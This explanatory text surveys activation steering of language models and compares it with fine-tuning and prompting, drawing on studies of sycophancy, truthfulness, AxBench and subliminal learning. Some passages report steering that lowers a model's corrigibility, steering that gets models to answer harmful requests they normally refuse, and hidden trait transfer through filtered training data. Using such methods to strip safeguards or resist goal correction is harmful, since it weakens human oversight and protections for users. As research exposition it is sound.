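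The main experiments used GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, whose vectors have 1,600 entries. An invented model with three entries is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the developer of the example assistant uses the one-word prompts "Correct" and "Agree" with a strength of 4:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Activations for "Correct" | (0.9, 0.4, 1.2) |
| Activations for "Agree" | (0.4, 0.9, 1.2) |
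| Difference | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| Difference multiplied by 4 | (2, −2, 0) |
| Activations for the Sydney message | (1, 3, 2) |
| Activations after steering | (3, 1, 2) |

The third entry is the same for both prompts, so it cancels and steering doesn't change it. Suppose also that the later layers subtract the second entry from the first and apply the function $\sigma$ used earlier to the difference, which gives the probability of a correction. Steering changes the difference from −2 to 2, so the probability rises from 12% to 88%.

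The second prompt helps to define the direction. When Turner and colleagues added the activations for "Love" to GPT-2-XL without subtracting those for "Hate", the model still continued "I hate you because" with insults. With the subtraction, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly" can make the model bring up weddings, even though both prompts mention them.

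Steering is harder with conditional instructions. One steering vector came from a pair of prompts, one promising to say a special phrase after the word "goose" and the other stating only "I can say goose". On a text about geese in New York, the steered model produced garbled sentences that did not include the phrase. The example assistant also needs conditional behaviour, so a vector for "correct the user" can work only if the model's own layers determine when the correction applies.

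### Why the later layers can use the vector

Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with a mixture of three texts' activations, although nobody had trained the model to continue from such a mixture. They explain their success with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a feature, such as affection, as a direction in its activations. On this account, moving the activations along that direction strengthens the feature for many different inputs. Researchers had earlier found that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies.

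Activation steering appears to do more than slip an extra word into the prompt. The researchers tested this with a vector that made GPT-2-XL's text angrier, computed from "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20. They replaced it with the difference between the two words' embeddings, which involves no processing by the first 20 layers. The embedding difference made the text little or no angrier, so those layers must produce most of the original vector's effect.

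A second test compared a wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of each text. Both made GPT-2-XL better at predicting wedding-related sentences, with the vector lowering perplexity by 12.5% and the word by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the vector lowered perplexity by 0.6%, while the word raised it by 13%. This is evidence that the vector works differently from a prompt, but a single word is a poor prompt, so the test doesn't show that steering is better than good prompting.

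### What the first experiments found

The best-known result comes from steering GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings. The model generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said", each 40 tokens long. Without steering, about 2% contained a wedding-related word. The researchers then tried steering at each of the 48 layers, using a vector computed from "weddings" and an empty prompt. The effect was already present at the first layer and peaked at layer 6, where more than 90% of continuations contained a wedding-related word. It declined at later layers.

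This effect is large, but the test was easy to pass, since a continuation counted if it contained any of nine words such as "bride" or "married". The vector did little damage to factual recall. On nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences, the correct word was about as likely to be among the model's top guesses with the vector as without it.

Later experiments applied the love and hate vector to two Meta models, OPT and LLaMA-3-8B, and measured side effects on the writing. Steering lowered OPT's average toxicity score by 16%, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised its disfluency by 55%, from 8.9 to 13.8. Disfluency is the perplexity of the text, calculated with a separate model, so higher values mean less natural writing. LLaMA-3's toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

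The effect on sentiment was larger. The models continued film reviews, and a classifier judged whether the continuation had switched to the opposite sentiment:

| Model and direction | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, positive to negative | 0.175 | 0.432 | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| OPT, negative to positive | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.38 | 20.95 |
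| LLaMA-3, positive to negative | 0.138 | 0.268 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA-3, negative to positive | 0.417 | 0.669 | 6.09 | 15.2 |

Steering worked in all four cases but made the writing less fluent each time. An assistant that corrected more users might still be an improvement even if its prose were clumsier, but a developer would need to measure both corrections and fluency.

### Averaging over many pairs

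A vector from one pair also contains whatever else distinguishes the two prompts, such as their rhythm or grammar. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters. For the example assistant, a question could be:

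"I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do you agree? (A) Yes. (B) No, it's Canberra."

The program runs the model with "(A)" appended, runs it again with "(B)", and records the activations at the letter. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the recordings for the two answers to question $i$, the steering vector for $N$ questions is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

This equals the average of the positive recordings minus the average of the negative ones, so researchers call it the difference in means. If the accidental differences vary independently from pair to pair, the noise they add shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so a hundred pairs leave a tenth as much noise as a single pair. Averaging doesn't remove an accidental difference that all the pairs share. If (A) were always the agreeing answer, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters,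 so the developer should make (B) the agreeing answer in half of the questions.

Contrastive activation addition also differs from the original method by adding the same vector at every token after the user's prompt, so the vector acts on each word of the answer.

The choice of layer matters because the vector should be added where the model already represents the relevant concept but later layers still use it. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, activations for refusing and complying separated clearly at layer 10, and steering worked best around layer 13. The vector from layer 13 also worked when added at several earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors computed from the pretrained model also steered the chat model, which suggests that alignment training left these directions largely unchanged.

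Steering had mixed results for sycophancy. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it, which should have raised the probability, also lowered it, to 0.60. Sycophancy responded least of the seven behaviours compared. For willingness to accept changes to the model's goals, which the researchers call corrigibility, subtracting the vector gave 0.45 and adding it gave 0.83.

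Steering changed free-form answers more clearly. In a blog post on the same project, Alex Turner reports that Anthropic's Claude 2 rated 8% of the 7-billion-weight model's answers as sycophantic without steering, 1% after subtracting the vector and 22% after adding it. But the vector came from questions about opinions, including political ones, and the test used questions such as whether to pretend to like a friend's dress. Neither set of questions tests whether an assistant corrects a false statement of fact.

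Subtracting the vector also lowered the 13-billion-weight model's average probability for the correct answer on a two-option version of the MMLU exam questions, from 0.63 to 0.58. Guessing would give 0.50, so the model lost more than a third of its margin over guessing, though Panickssery and colleagues describe the effects on MMLU as not significant. The same subtraction slightly improved the model's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

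The method adds the same vector for every prompt, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. In the invented model, suppose a user correctly says that the capital is Canberra, and the activations are (0, 4, 2). The chance of a needless correction is then 2%. Adding (2, −2, 0), which repairs the Sydney conversation, makes the first two entries equal here and raises that chance to 50%.

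### Choosing attention heads with probes

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) independently developed a similar method, described in *Inference-Time Intervention*, to make models more truthful. They started from evidence that a model, like the example assistant, can contain some information about what is true that is missing from its answers. On TruthfulQA, a simple classifier that read the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

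Their method acts on individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream:

1. The model reads 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each with a label saying whether the answer is true. The program records every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, the program trains a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the head's output by a list of adjustable numbers and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true. It trains on four fifths of the pairs and tests on the rest.
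3. The program selects the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
4. For each selected head, it finds a direction from false to true. This can be the probe's own direction or the difference in means.
5. At every new token, the program shifts each selected head's output along its direction.

The shift is $\alpha s u$, where $u$ is the direction, $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $s = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 10$, the output moves by 2. Scaling by $s$ keeps the same strength from being very small for one head and very large for another.

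The intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models usually grade the answers on this test, and Li and colleagues found that these graders slightly overestimated truthfulness compared with human judges. A model can also score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so the main metric multiplies the truthfulness and informativeness scores. Raising $\alpha$ favours caution over helpfulness, and the researchers let the user choose its value.

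Representation engineering, a broader term from Zou and colleagues (2023), covers both finding a concept in a model's activations and changing the activations to control it, though Panickssery and colleagues treat it as another name for activation engineering. Zou and colleagues proposed several ways of extracting concepts such as honesty and emotion, and also tested the difference in means. Alex Turner recounts that in one of their experiments, subtracting a "memorisation" vector cut the recitation of quotations from 89% to 37% without harming performance on a set of historical questions.

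The same vector can also be used to monitor a model. Panickssery and colleagues compared the activations at each token with their refusal vector and found a positive match on phrases such as "I cannot help". A developer could similarly use a sycophancy vector to flag replies for review without changing them.

### What "without optimisation" means

The paper on activation addition first appeared with the subtitle *Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. Strictly speaking, the difference in means does solve an optimisation problem, but one with a known formula for its answer. Let $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$ be the difference for pair $i$. The vector closest to all the differences minimises

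$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert d_i - v\rVert^2$$

The slope of this sum with respect to $v$ is $-2\sum_i (d_i - v)$, which is zero exactly when $v$ is the average of the $d_i$. If three pairs differ by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in one entry, the average is 0.5 and the sum of squares is 0.08. Changing $v$ to 0.4 or 0.6 raises the sum to 0.11. The program can therefore calculate the best value directly, whereas gradient descent would approach it in steps. Subramani and colleagues (2022) had already steered a language model with added vectors, but they needed a gradient search to find each vector.

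Inference-time intervention is a partial exception because it uses optimisation to train its probes. But the probes are tiny, and training them doesn't require backpropagating through the language model.

The least-squares problem fits the steering vector to activations and doesn't measure whether the assistant corrects anyone. The vector can therefore fit the contrast pairs perfectly and still have no useful effect, whereas a fine-tuning loss falls only if the desired answers become more probable. The developer has to test the steered model and, if the result is poor, change the prompts, the layer or the strength and test again.

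Turner and colleagues report that they chose the layer and strength by grid search, usually trying layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20. They say good settings are stable enough that users don't need to repeat the search each time. But five of their published examples use five different combinations, with layers from 6 to 24 and strengths from 1 to 15. In one failed example, a strength of 100 made the text incoherent.

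Li and colleagues tested a range of values for both $K$ and $\alpha$, and say they have no theoretical argument for the best ones. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and limited the steering strength after seeing that large values damaged the text. They chose the layer using the same 50 questions on which they report the multiple-choice results, so those results may somewhat overstate the method's effect. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also reports testing every layer, in models with up to 70 billion weights.

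Alex Turner argues that steering can also extract more from the same data than fine-tuning can. Once a model chooses the letter A with near certainty, the loss is almost zero, so further training on that question teaches it almost nothing. The activations after A and B can still differ in many ways, and subtracting one from the other captures all of those differences, including irrelevant ones. This plausibly explains why a vector made from multiple-choice questions affects free-form answers.

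### How the claim of cheapness changed

The 2023 versions of the activation addition paper make the broad claim that the method takes far less computing and effort to implement than fine-tuning and RLHF, and needs no labelled data. In June 2023, Li and colleagues similarly wrote that reinforcement learning methods require "huge annotation and computation resources", whereas their own method could locate truthful heads and directions with as few as 40 samples.

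In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues reported that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on two GPUs, while generating a steering vector took less than five minutes on one. That is 20 GPU-minutes for fine-tuning and fewer than 5 for steering, a saving of at least three quarters. The steering figure excludes the time needed to find the best layer. The researchers also didn't tune the fine-tuning settings, so a better run might have taken more or less time.

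Turner and colleagues had narrowed their claim by the October 2024 version of their paper. They emphasised that activation addition uses no machine optimisation and works with a single pair of data points, and they stated that they had not compared it with fine-tuning. In the discussion, they still called fine-tuning "significantly more costly" and described prompting as "even cheaper" than activation addition. The facts about how the method works are well supported, but Turner and colleagues only inferred the size of the saving over fine-tuning from those facts.

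### Four different savings

The word "cheaper" combines savings in labels, backward passes, the time needed to try an idea, and storage. They differ greatly in size.

Activation steering can require far fewer labelled examples, because one pair of prompts may replace hundreds or thousands of them. The reduction is smaller for later methods such as contrastive activation addition, which needs a dataset that marks which answer shows the behaviour, although GPT-4 wrote two of the seven datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. Every method also needs test questions to check the result.

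Comparisons with RLHF exaggerate this saving, because InstructGPT's ranked prompts helped produce a general assistant, while a steering vector shifts one property of a model. The Llama 2 Chat models that Panickssery and colleagues steered had already been trained with RLHF. For correcting one narrow fault, it is fairer to compare steering with fine-tuning on a small dataset.

Leaving out backward passes saves only a third of the arithmetic per example if the program runs both texts of a contrast pair in full. By the earlier rule, fine-tuning takes 6 operations per weight per token, while the pair's two forward passes take 4. Since the two texts differ only in the last letter, the program can process the question once, which reduces the figure to close to 2. It can also stop at the layer where it records the activations. If that is layer 13 of 32, the figure falls to about 0.8, roughly a seventh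 of what fine-tuning takes on the same question. Any larger saving in computing has to come from using fewer examples.

Steering also takes less memory than training, since it runs on any machine that can run the model. LoRA had already brought the memory for training close to that level, except for the activations stored for the backward pass. Steering's remaining memory advantage is mainly that it doesn't have to store them.

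The most practical saving may be the time needed to try an idea. Turner and colleagues found most of their example pairs in minutes, and the first author produced several striking results in his first hour. If a pair such as "Correct" minus "Agree" fails, a developer can try another immediately, without collecting new examples or waiting for a training run. The published results were somewhat selected, since the researchers tried various pairs and published the most compelling of three completions for each.

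Quick trials also depend on access to the model's activations. Turner and colleagues note that commercial interfaces generally don't provide it, so an outside developer who can only send text to a model can optimise its prompt but can't steer its activations.

The difference between activation steering and fine-tuning is proportionally largest in storage. A vector with 4,096 entries takes 8 KB at 16 bits per entry, compared with 44 MB for the rank-8 LoRA adapter described earlier and 16 GB for a full set of weights. Applying the vector takes 4,096 additions per token, which is negligible beside the model's 16 billion operations. Because the original weights don't change, the developer can switch the vector off or adjust its strength for a single conversation.

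Alex Turner says that steering has "zero inference-time cost", because a developer can add the vector permanently to one of the model's bias terms. Steering then requires no extra step when the model runs. But the vector also affects every token of every conversation, including the user's own text, so a server that uses one copy of the model for everyone can't set a different strength for each user.

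## What changes when the steering vector is itself trained?

Training a steering vector requires example answers or preference pairs, a loss and a backward pass, which are most of what activation steering was meant to avoid. The model's weights stay frozen, and the trained vector is still small. In one detailed comparison with ten example answers per task, a partly trained form of steering clearly beat LoRA on two of four models, but it also used up to 200 labelled prompts. Other studies show that a vector can reproduce much of the effect of some training runs, although finding that vector may also take a long training run.

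### Between a vector and an adapter

Wu and colleagues introduced representation fine-tuning (ReFT) in 2024. It freezes the weights and trains small matrices that change the activations. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use a version that resembles LoRA applied to activations. At rank 1, it replaces a token's residual-stream vector $h$ with

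$$h' = h + (a\cdot h + b)\,u$$

Here $u$ is a direction and $a\cdot h + b$ is the strength. The vector $a$ has one number for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a single number. Training sets $u$, $a$ and $b$.

An ordinary steering vector is the special case where $a$ is zero, so every token gets the same strength $b$. A developer can compute $u$ from contrast pairs or train it, and can choose $b$ by testing several values or train it too. Steering and fine-tuning therefore differ in how many of these numbers are trained. When the residual stream has 4,096 entries, rank-1 ReFT trains 8,193 numbers per layer, and a trained steering vector has 4,096.

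The backward pass can stop at the layer where the vector is added. If that is layer 13 of 32, training takes about 3.2 operations per weight per token by the earlier rule, compared with about 4 for LoRA and 6 for full fine-tuning. This is a modest saving in computation per example, and the developer again needs examples of the desired answers.

### Vectors trained on preference pairs

Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the DPO loss to a steering vector instead of the weights. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, set out its objective. Let $h$ be the activations at the chosen layer, $v$ the vector, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability that the frozen layers above assign to answer $y$. For each pair, the program sets $s$ to 1 or −1 at random and minimises

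$$\ell = -\log\sigma\!\left(s\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid h+sv)}{\pi(y_w\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid h+sv)}{\pi(y_l\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

The loss falls if adding the vector favours the preferred answer when $s$ is 1, or if subtracting it favours the rejected answer when $s$ is −1. A single run therefore produces a vector that works in both directions.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and adding the vector gives the Canberra correction a log-ratio of +2 and the agreement a log-ratio of −1. The loss is 0.55, as in the DPO example. If subtracting the vector gives log-ratios of −1.5 and +0.5, the bracket is −2. Multiplying it by $\beta$ and the negative sign gives a margin of +0.2, so the loss is 0.60.

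BiPO needs preference pairs, as DPO does. It doesn't need a second copy of the model, because the same frozen model without the vector serves as the reference.

RePS (2025) also trains on preferences in both directions, but its loss doesn't use the reference probabilities. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that RePS varies the steering strength during training, which improves the results and makes them more consistent. A related method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction on example answers.

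Training doesn't guarantee a better vector. Bounhar and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language. On questions that named a Portuguese-speaking country, the model scored 26.2% without steering, 31.2% with BiPO, which trains the vector, and 42.8% with contrastive activation addition, which doesn't. For four Arabic-speaking regions, the model averaged 23.9% with BiPO and 21.7% both with contrastive activation addition and without steering.

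BiPO may have needed longer training, since its loss was still above 0.3 after 600 steps in the runs plotted in the paper that proposes YaPO. YaPO trains the vector in the space of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Its loss fell below 0.1 in under 150 steps, and it scored 44.0% on the Portuguese questions and 24.7% on the Arabic ones.

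### Letting the strength depend on the text

In the earlier invented model, the fixed vector that repaired the Sydney conversation also made needless corrections more likely for a user who said Canberra. Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), the method of Hsu and colleagues, uses the ReFT formula above but trains only $a$ and $b$:

1. The developer collects up to 200 prompts, half of which contain the concept. The frozen model reads them, and a probe fitted to its activations supplies a direction $u$ for each layer.
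2. The developer collects ten prompts with example completions. The prompts don't mention the desired behaviour, but the completions show it. For instance, a prompt states a programming problem, and the completion solves it in C++.
3. Gradient descent starts with $a$ and $b$ at zero and adjusts them in every layer to make the completions more probable. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning.
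4. When the model answers a new prompt, the program computes a new strength for every token and layer.

In the invented model, the direction was (0.5, −0.5, 0). Suppose training produces $a = (4, 0, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The Sydney activations, (1, 3, 2), then get a strength of 4, and the chance of a correction rises to 88% as before. The Canberra activations, (0, 4, 2), get a strength of 0, so the chance of a needless correction stays at 2%. This works because the first entry happens to differ between the two cases. In a real model, training can produce such a rule only if the activations already differ between true and false claims.

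Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks with four models of 1 to 70 billion weights. The tasks included solving mathematics problems step by step, translating into Chinese or French, and answering harmful requests that a model would normally refuse. Each task had 50 test prompts, which did not name the behaviour. GPT-5 mini or an exact-match check scored the answers.

CLAS scored higher than fixed-strength steering with the same directions on all four models, by 8 to 21 percentage points on average. The gain was 34 points on mathematics but only 1.5 on positive sentiment, and CLAS did 4.8 points worse on ornate vocabulary. Fixed strengths seem to be enough for changes of tone. Correcting only false claims is a conditional task, so it may benefit more from a variable strength, but none of the 11 tasks tested this.

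Two further experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers used the same loss to train one fixed strength per layer, the models averaged only 36% to 54%, less than with a fixed strength chosen by grid search, so gradient training alone doesn't account for the improvement. When they replaced the probe's directions with random ones and trained $a$ and $b$ as before, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.4%, compared with 65.1% for fixed-strength steering along the probe's directions and 86.5% for normal CLAS. A random direction contains no information about the task, so much of the improvement must come from the trained strengths.

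Training was also much faster than searching for a fixed strength. The table gives the average time per task in seconds:

| Model | Training the strengths (CLAS) | Grid search for one strength |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 | 3,623 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 218 | 10,604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 195 | 3,910 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68 | 2,130 |

Grid search is slow because the model has to write answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each candidate strength. CLAS needs one forward and one backward pass for each example at each step. It took less time than grid search here, even though steering was supposed to avoid the backward pass. The times exclude finding the directions, and the researchers report none for LoRA or ReFT. Those methods minimise the same loss on the same ten examples as CLAS, so their runs should take a similar amount of time.

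### How the trained strengths compare with LoRA and ReFT

Hsu and colleagues report that CLAS matches or exceeds LoRA and ReFT when data is scarce. These are the average scores on ten tasks, with rank 1 for LoRA and ReFT:

| Model | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed-strength steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
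| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 52.5 |

Each average covers 500 test prompts, so a score near 85 has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. CLAS's lead over LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B is well within that margin. Its leads over LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B are much larger than chance would explain, but on the smallest model it trails both fine-tuning methods.

The table leaves out the task of answering harmful requests, where CLAS scored 65% to 88% and the fine-tuned models scored 2% or less. LoRA training on this task lowered the models' average scores over all 11 tasks by 45 to 67 points. Such a large drop suggests these runs damaged the models, perhaps because of unsuitable settings.

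CLAS also used the labelled prompts, up to 200 per task, which LoRA and ReFT did not, so the comparison isn't equal in data. Hsu and colleagues note that a label for a prompt is much cheaper than a written completion. That makes CLAS attractive where labels are easy to get, but its lead doesn't show that steering learns more from the same data. LoRA might also have done better with other settings. At rank 4, it reached 84.2% on Qwen and 67.9% on the smallest Llama, although higher ranks did not help consistently.

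An ordinary prompt that named the task also scored close to CLAS, averaging 86.8% on Qwen and 55.9% on the smallest Llama over the same ten tasks.

With more example completions, the advantage of CLAS mostly disappeared. This table averages the four models' scores over all 11 tasks:

| Example completions | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
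| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

LoRA scores higher with 100 examples, and CLAS scores higher with 450. LoRA's score fell with more data, so its settings probably didn't suit the largest set. The results support using CLAS when a developer has about ten good answers and a supply of cheap labels, but they don't establish a lasting advantage over fine-tuning.

The probe's directions can also serve as monitors, like the refusal vector described earlier. On average across layers, they detected whether a prompt contained the concept with 93% to 97% accuracy, compared with 70% to 74% for LoRA's directions. The gap is partly by design, because only the probe was trained on labels to detect the concept.

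### Training strength and direction together

A developer who trains the direction of a steering vector usually still has to choose its strength afterwards. Bao and colleagues note that this means sampling hundreds of answers for every vector. They avoid this search by training the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$.

Only the product $\alpha v$ reaches the model, so splitting it into $\alpha$ and $v$ adds no new behaviour, but it lets the developer set a separate learning rate for each. Bao and colleagues use a theory of how training changes as networks get wider to derive that wider models need a lower rate for $v$ and a higher rate for $\alpha$. In their scheme, a model with four times as many entries in its residual stream needs half the rate for $v$ and twice the rate for $\alpha$. The developer still has to tune these rates and the starting values once for a given layer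 of a model, but can then reuse them for later vectors.

Bao and colleagues add their steering vector to only a few tokens of the prompt and leave the generated answer alone. The vector still affects the answer because attention reads the information the model has stored for the prompt tokens. They report that prompt-only vectors beat vectors applied to every token on AxBench, which tests how well a method brings a given concept into answers, and that they better balance keeping the model's general abilities with resisting attempts to suppress the concept.

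HyperSteer (2025), by Sun and colleagues, trains a separate network that generates steering vectors on demand. Most of the data and computing goes into training this network, and each further vector requires only running it. This could be worthwhile for a company that needs vectors for hundreds of behaviours, but hardly for a developer who wants to correct one fault in the example assistant.

### Reproducing a training run with a vector

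Researchers have also asked how much of a finished training run's effect a vector can reproduce. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) studied eight image and video generators that had already undergone reinforcement learning. They are diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and use transformer layers to turn it into an image or video over many small steps.

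The researchers froze each original model and added trainable vectors to the outputs of its layers. They adjusted the vectors to minimise the average squared difference between the steered model's predictions and those of the version trained with reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_{\text{steered}}(x)-f_{\text{RL}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The same vectors applied to every prompt and every token. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they contained 288,768 numbers, 1.5% as many as the LoRA adapter from the reinforcement learning run. The team also computed vectors without training, by averaging the differences between the two models' activations. The table shows how much of the original gain each approach recovered on that model:

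| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Images that people prefer | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Correct written text in images | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| The requested objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |

The trained vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain across all six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% for the two video models. The vectors also reproduced side effects. One model trained on human preferences kept only 52% of the original variety among images for the same prompt, and so did the steered model.

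A fixed vector can help a model write different words in different images, even though the vector contains no words, because the frozen layers supply them. When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens use the original, unsteered information from the text tokens, only 20.5% of the vectors' gain in text accuracy remained. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept 26.4% of its gain in the same test, so both gains depend largely on changes to the information that passes from the text tokens to the image tokens.

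The team also trained vectors from zero with reinforcement learning, without using the finished model. These vectors achieved 103.6% of the original gain for human preference and 104.6% for text. The runs took 123 and 183 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. Fitting vectors to a finished image model took only 6 to 17 GPU-hours on the older H100, but that excludes the training of the finished model. Using a vector therefore makes the stored result much smaller but still requires a long training run.

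Supervised fine-tuning was harder to reproduce with steering vectors. The researchers used DreamBooth, which teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures, to teach a model six fictional people from ten images each. Steering vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, compared with 81% to 91% for LoRA adapters of the same size. The vectors captured a person's general appearance but missed details of identity. But after reinforcement learning, same-size adapters showed no clear advantage over the vectors.

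Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. The contrast with DreamBooth is consistent with this, but the two experiments differ in training method and task. Learning new faces requires information that the original model lacks, and supervised fine-tuning for a familiar skill might be easier to imitate by steering. All eight models were trained with policy-gradient methods, so the results don't cover DPO.

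Sinii and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for language models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. This agrees with the TinyLoRA experiments, where training a few hundred parameters gave most of the gain.

### When fine-tuning produces a steering vector

Fine-tuning can also create something close to a steering vector without anyone intending it. The evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on those numbers, and it showed the same preference, although the data contained no mention of animals.

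Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a single direction in the activations. They computed a teacher vector by subtracting the model's average activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction such as "You love cats." Fine-tuning on 10,000 samples moved the student's activations steadily towards this vector, whereas fine-tuning on numbers from a neutral teacher hardly did.

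Interventions show that the steering direction affects the transfer of preferences. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher generated its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Adding the student's learned direction to the original model produced the preference without fine-tuning, and resetting the student along that direction removed more than half of the preference. The strength of steering also helped predict which preferences would transfer. The steering vectors for four of the 16 animals had no effect in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of those four preferences passed to the student.

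Steering a model has visible effects, such as making it talk about cats, and faint effects on unrelated output, such as which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the visible effects, but a student model trained on the remaining data can still reduce its loss by learning the same vector. The faint effects depend on how a particular model represents concepts, which would explain why this transfer usually fails between different models.

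In Qwen, adding the vector did not fully reproduce the preference, and removing it did not fully eliminate it. The results were less clear after longer training. Blank and colleagues found the transfer with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but not with full fine-tuning or plain gradient descent. They did not test whether sycophancy transfers in the same way. If it does, a developer who uses LoRA to train the example assistant on answers from a sycophantic copy of the same model could pass on the fault even after deleting every sycophantic answer.

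## Does steering control behaviour as well as training and prompting?

In the broadest direct comparison, prompting controlled two small models best, fine-tuning came second, and steering with vectors computed from averaged activations did much worse. Some later studies rank steering above fine-tuning for traits such as truthfulness, but those studies did little or nothing to tune the fine-tuning runs. Steering is also less predictable, because the same vector can help with one prompt and do harm with another.

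### How AxBench compares the methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested how well each method makes a model work a given concept into its answers. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that lists the features of sparse autoencoders with short descriptions, mostly by language models. One example is "references to rental services and associated equipment". The researchers drew 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the test had four steps:

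1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that contain the concept. The Gemma model's own answers to 72 other instructions served as examples without it. Each example cost less than \$0.00006, so the whole set cost less than a cent.
2. Each method learned from this set. Fine-tuning used only the 72 answers that contain the concept, while the difference in means used both halves. For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction from the concept's description, which required no training examples.
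3. The altered model answered ten ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection. For steering, a program tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions and used the other five for the score.
4. GPT-4o mini graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$).

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

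$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but any grade of 0 makes the overall score 0. So a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0, as does an answer about rental equipment that ignores the question.

The table shows the average scores. The last column gives the share of concepts on which a method beat the sparse autoencoder, with ties counted as half.

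| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Average | Wins against sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (a low-rank form of ReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
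| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Vector trained on the fine-tuning loss | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts on the smaller model, so its average isn't directly comparable with the others. The paper's text gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for the difference in means, which don't match its table.

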